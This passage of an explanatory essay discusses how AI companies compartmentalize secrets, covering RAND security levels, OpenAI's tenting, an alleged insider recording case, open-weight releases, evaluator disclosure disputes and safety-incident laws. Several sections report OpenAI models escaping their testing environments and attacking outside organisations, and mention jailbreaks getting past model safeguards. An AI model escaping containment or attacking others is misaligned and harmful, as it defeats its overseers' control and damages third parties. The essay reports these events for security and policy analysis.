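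The study could not settle this, partly because most participants specialised in security. RAND's breakdown of their expertise lists only one participant in AI research. Researchers would know more about how much a delayed answer or a missed conversation slows their work.

The levels rest on expert judgement, supported by individual historical cases. The researchers did not measure how often companies at different levels lose insights, so nobody can tell from the scheme how much moving from ISL2 to ISL3 reduces the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the scheme a starting point. The experts also met in May 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at searching large collections of code and documents.

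### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Some companies had begun dividing up their insights before RAND defined its levels. In the 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked Amodei about security. Amodei said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited who knew about each "compute multiplier", an insight that has the same effect as having more computing power. This is compartmentalization by individual insight, which is finer than RAND's example of one compartment per team.

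In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was using "tenting", in which only employees who had been read in to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises the report, gives the o1 model as an example. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive labs, disconnected some systems from outside networks and blocked internet connections by default. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to the company.

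Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person said. This suggests that at first the tents had nothing like Dr. Chen's summary, which gives an outsider one answer without admitting her to the whole project. The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to the particular things they needed.

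Other OpenAI employees thought that the company shared too much internally. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff had been warning top executives and the board about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

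OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Both accounts could be accurate. The company may have put tents around projects such as o1 while leaving the rest of its code open to most engineers. If so, its protection depended on how well it judged which projects were sensitive. It has since put more effort into security. In August 2026, according to one of the sources, it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. In November, OpenAI announced that an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

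Reuters published its story soon after OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), they found it behind a television on about 30 September 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and product plans. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had worked there since July 2025. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings.

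Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reported further allegations that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents. No court has convicted him. In early December, prosecutors asked a judge to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

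If the allegations are true, the engineer was an insider trying to get past a need-to-know rule, and the rule alone did not keep him out of the room. RAND's experts had added recorders inside the building to the list of threats for this reason. A recording of one meeting is no use to someone trying to steal weights, but it could contain several insights. Strict limits on access to code would not have protected anything the executives said aloud. OpenAI found the device within days, and its security cameras helped identify a suspect.

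### AI assistants that cross compartments

Companies now also have to decide what their AI systems may read. Many give employees an assistant that can search internal code and documents. If it can open every compartment, an employee who asks an innocent question may receive an answer based on files she has no permission to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about this risk.

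Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, an assistant that had read both ALPINE and SUMMIT files could answer only people who belong to both compartments, and at ISL5 nobody does. A company can avoid this by applying least privilege to the assistant, starting a fresh session for each employee and giving the assistant only that employee's permissions. Dr. Chen's assistant could then search SUMMIT and the summary that ALPINE had released to her, but nothing else from ALPINE.

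Limiting permissions works for files that the assistant looks up to answer a question, but not if the company has trained the assistant's model on documents from both compartments, because the model may have absorbed their contents into its weights. At ISL2, companies should therefore review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. ISL4 also allows only coding assistants that run locally. However, an assistant confined to one compartment cannot detect that another team has already solved the same problem.

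An AI assistant can also make ordinary access more dangerous. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, the engineer in the OpenAI case used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Even if he had permission to open every document, the tool spared him the work of finding them. OpenAI's shared repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred people from searching it for secrets, but AI agents can now do the searching.

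Some AI systems also act on their own, so companies have to treat them as possible insider threats. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from their testing environments and attacked other organisations, months after two employees had warned executives about weak security. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, because the incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

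A full record of a model's work inside a compartment will contain some of that compartment's secrets. A security team that monitors models by reading the records from every compartment therefore has access as broad as the administrators' in the earlier leak calculation. The company can reduce this risk by keeping each compartment's records under its own access list and sending the central team only alerts, but the team may then miss patterns visible only across several compartments.

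## Which AI weights and research should be secret, and from whom

An AI company can withhold a model's weights, research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and facts about risks and incidents. An argument for hiding one of these may not apply to another. For example, a company could justify withholding the weights of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because anyone with suitable computers could run the model if the weights were published. That argument doesn't justify hiding the fact that the same model broke out of a test environment. Disclosing it may embarrass the company, but nobody can use that fact to build a weapon or a competing product.

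The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew part of this distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness about capabilities to tighten the race between developers, leaving less time for safety work, but thought openness about safety measures was probably good. But the categories can overlap. For example, a new technique might make a model cheaper to run and harder to monitor. Outsiders may need to know about the loss of monitoring, but the company would struggle to explain it without hinting at the technique.

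### Releasing weights

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody monitors what they ask it. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models may therefore be too dangerous to release, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the benefits of openness by giving selected researchers access.

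Models can also leak when companies share them only with selected outsiders. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe two cases in a proposal on security for auditors. Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the weights appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received it. Neither leak led to a known disaster, and the LLaMA leak prompted a lot of open research.

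Defenders of open weights say that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds to what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, calls this added risk "marginal risk" and found that most research on misuse had not measured it. OpenAI tried to measure it before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and in biology it did at most slightly better than existing open models. The weakness of this test is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten models could each add a little risk and pass, even though together they add a lot.

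Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. Anyone can download the model and repeat such a test without DeepSeek's permission. But while DeepSeek can fix the problem in its next version, it can't fix the copies people already have.

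Developers may be able to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for fairly small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, though they could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

The other main argument for open weights is that they would stop a few companies from controlling the technology, as Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. But greater computing power would also let the largest companies get the most out of a public model, so giving everyone the same weights would not give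 everyone equal power. It also may not help much against a pathogen, which could cost far less to make than to stop. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

The benefit of keeping one model closed depends on how soon an open model catches up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Three months is enough time to patch some software, but closing one model won't keep a dangerous ability out of public hands for long unless the developers of open models also withhold it.

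### Publishing research, and how long secrets last

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for keeping capability research secret. He argued that the leading companies' algorithmic insights would soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger, and that China would steal them unless security improved greatly. He also thought a secure lead would make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and fix problems without being overtaken.

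The best argument against secrecy is that rivals soon rediscover what is kept secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released a version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which had similar scores on many tests, and described how it had trained the model. Secrecy had given OpenAI a lead of about four months. DeepSeek had the advantage of already knowing from o1 that the approach worked.

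Secrets in cryptography have lasted longer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently published it in 1977. IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers, by 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990. A secret probably lasts longer when few capable people are looking for it, and a great many are looking in AI, with AI systems to help them.

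A short-lived secret can still be worth keeping if the holder uses the time. Aschenbrenner's argument requires a lead of only months, but it also depends on the leader spending those months on safety, which secrecy alone does not ensure.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of openness sometimes cite the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow this rule can publish a cipher and let experts attack it. If a key leaks, its users can replace it.

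The principle works well for many of the security measures that AI companies use. A company should not have to rely on thieves being ignorant of how its access lists or encryption work. But it does not follow that the company should publish what those measures protect. Weights and insights are more like the messages a cipher protects, which Kerckhoffs did not propose publishing. If the ALPINE training recipe from RAND's example leaked, the company could not issue a new recipe that made the old one useless to a competitor. Likewise, it can train a new model after someone steals its weights, but the stolen one will keep working.

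It is harder to decide whether to keep secret the filters that block dangerous requests. Outside attacks would show whether they work, as with a cipher, but a good cipher survives years of public attack, while people regularly get past the filters on AI models. Publishing every detail of a filter would help attackers find its gaps, so a company may do better to let selected testers attack it first.

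### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, extended secrecy to safety research. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. Soares worried that research into making AI understandable might also show others how to make it more capable. He also wanted researchers to follow their ideas without stopping to ask whether each was safe to publish.

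In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research and said it was moving away from it. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since MIRI had always considered the problem very hard, and researchers who publish their work haven't solved it either. But most of the results are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were dangerous or just weak, with flaws that critics could have pointed out.

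### Who can notice danger

Letting fewer people see a secret makes a leak less likely, but it also makes it less likely that someone will notice a problem. Suppose each person who can examine a model has a 5% chance of noticing a certain flaw and reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 64% with 20 people and 99% with 100. At the leak rate used earlier for an intelligence agency, 0.1% per person, going from 20 people to 100 also raises the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to almost 10%. These numbers are invented, and five experts may notice flaws that a hundred people who aren't looking would miss. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of wider access with less risk by choosing carefully whom to admit, as long as it doesn't choose only people who agree with it.

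Daniel Kokotajlo applies this concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He left OpenAI in 2024 and leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that a company that builds AGI may use it internally first and hide it from the public and even from most employees. A small group would then judge whether the system was safe, while competing with rivals and wanting to conclude that it was. Outside scientists could not correct the group's mistakes, and its leaders would gain enormous power that few people knew about.

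He had earlier told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. OpenAI has denied a similar charge about its economic research and said it had expanded that work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

Kokotajlo's argument does not require companies to publish weights. In 2024, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that companies disclose dangerous new capabilities, the goals they train their models to follow, and their reasons for believing the models are safe. Most of this would do little to help a rival copy the model.

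In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) also treat companies' private internal development of AI as a serious threat to society. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had explained the concern at length in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Outside scrutiny tends to begin when a company releases a model, but by then the company may already have used the model to automate its research. A flawed model could therefore influence its successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

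Companies also have serious reasons for confidentiality. A full account of how a model misbehaved can reveal how the company trained it, and a report on its dangerous abilities may give criminals ideas. If each employee could decide alone what outsiders need to know, access lists would do little to protect secrets. These reasons apply most strongly to technical details and least to the fact that something went wrong.

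### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models attacked organisations including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Mikita Balesni, a colleague who had also worked on the investigation. It also dismissed Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

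OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of a pattern of misconduct and said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

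The three gave different accounts of their dismissals, as described in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. The letter also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

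OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for helping an auditor. Publishing the evidence might expose the same information again, but an independent reviewer could examine it privately and check the decision. Wang's account, if true, describes an ordinary failure of need-to-know, in which someone keeps access after the duty that justified it has ended. Korbak's account raises the question of who decides what an outside investigator needs.

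### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies then sought significant control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to explain a model's risks.

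According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

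Readers can learn from such a notice that something is missing, but not whether the missing part would change the conclusion. It would help more if a second evaluator could read the full report and certify that the cuts left its conclusions intact. Companies can also refuse to admit an evaluator. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports that the institute, a government body, would not get to test the companies' new models.

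### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain objected to a contract clause that bans them from criticising the company for life. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over Google's military AI work and decided to speak despite the clause. Colleagues then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee as saying the public "wants to know and deserves to know" about potential harms.

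Google replied that it does not enforce the ban against former employees, that staff can raise concerns internally, and that it has removed the lifetime provision from new contracts. It had not changed older contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an employee who thought the only purpose of an unenforceable clause was "to basically intimidate people".

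An AI lab can protect its secrets without a non-disparagement clause, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already forbids former employees from revealing a training method. A non-disparagement clause also restricts their opinions about public facts. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose little by removing it from the old contracts.

### Partial disclosure

Volkov and colleagues propose letting auditors examine weights in secure reading rooms like those where American officials read compartmented intelligence. Auditors would hand in their phones, and guards would stop them from taking storage devices in or out. They could study the model's internal workings, which they can't do if the company only lets them send it questions. The proposal leaves open whether working this way would slow auditors by 20% or by a factor of ten. The rooms would also protect weights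 better than insights, which auditors could remember, and separate rules would be needed on what auditors may publish.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection does not cover every employee, or every conversation with a journalist or outside evaluator. Compartmentalization can make the protection harder to use, because someone who sees only one part of a project may lack the evidence to recognise a catastrophic risk.

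SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. California exempts the reports from its public records law, which lets companies tell officials things they would not tell competitors, but the public must then trust officials to act on what they learn. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign state had stolen its best model.

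In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, but they recommended moving faster to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect.

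This works like a sanitized summary, since a website owner can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works. But nobody can tell from it which systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers cannot check the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. The US government's notices seemed inconsistent about the danger. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies reported in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). With so few details available, people online speculated that much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate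 threat'*.

The two separate discoveries support the argument that secrets do not last, and the companies warned that labs outside the United States are also doing research. But both companies have enormous computing power and some of the world's best models, so a smaller group might need much longer to make the same discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how far apart the two discoveries were. The statement gives no date for publishing the methods.
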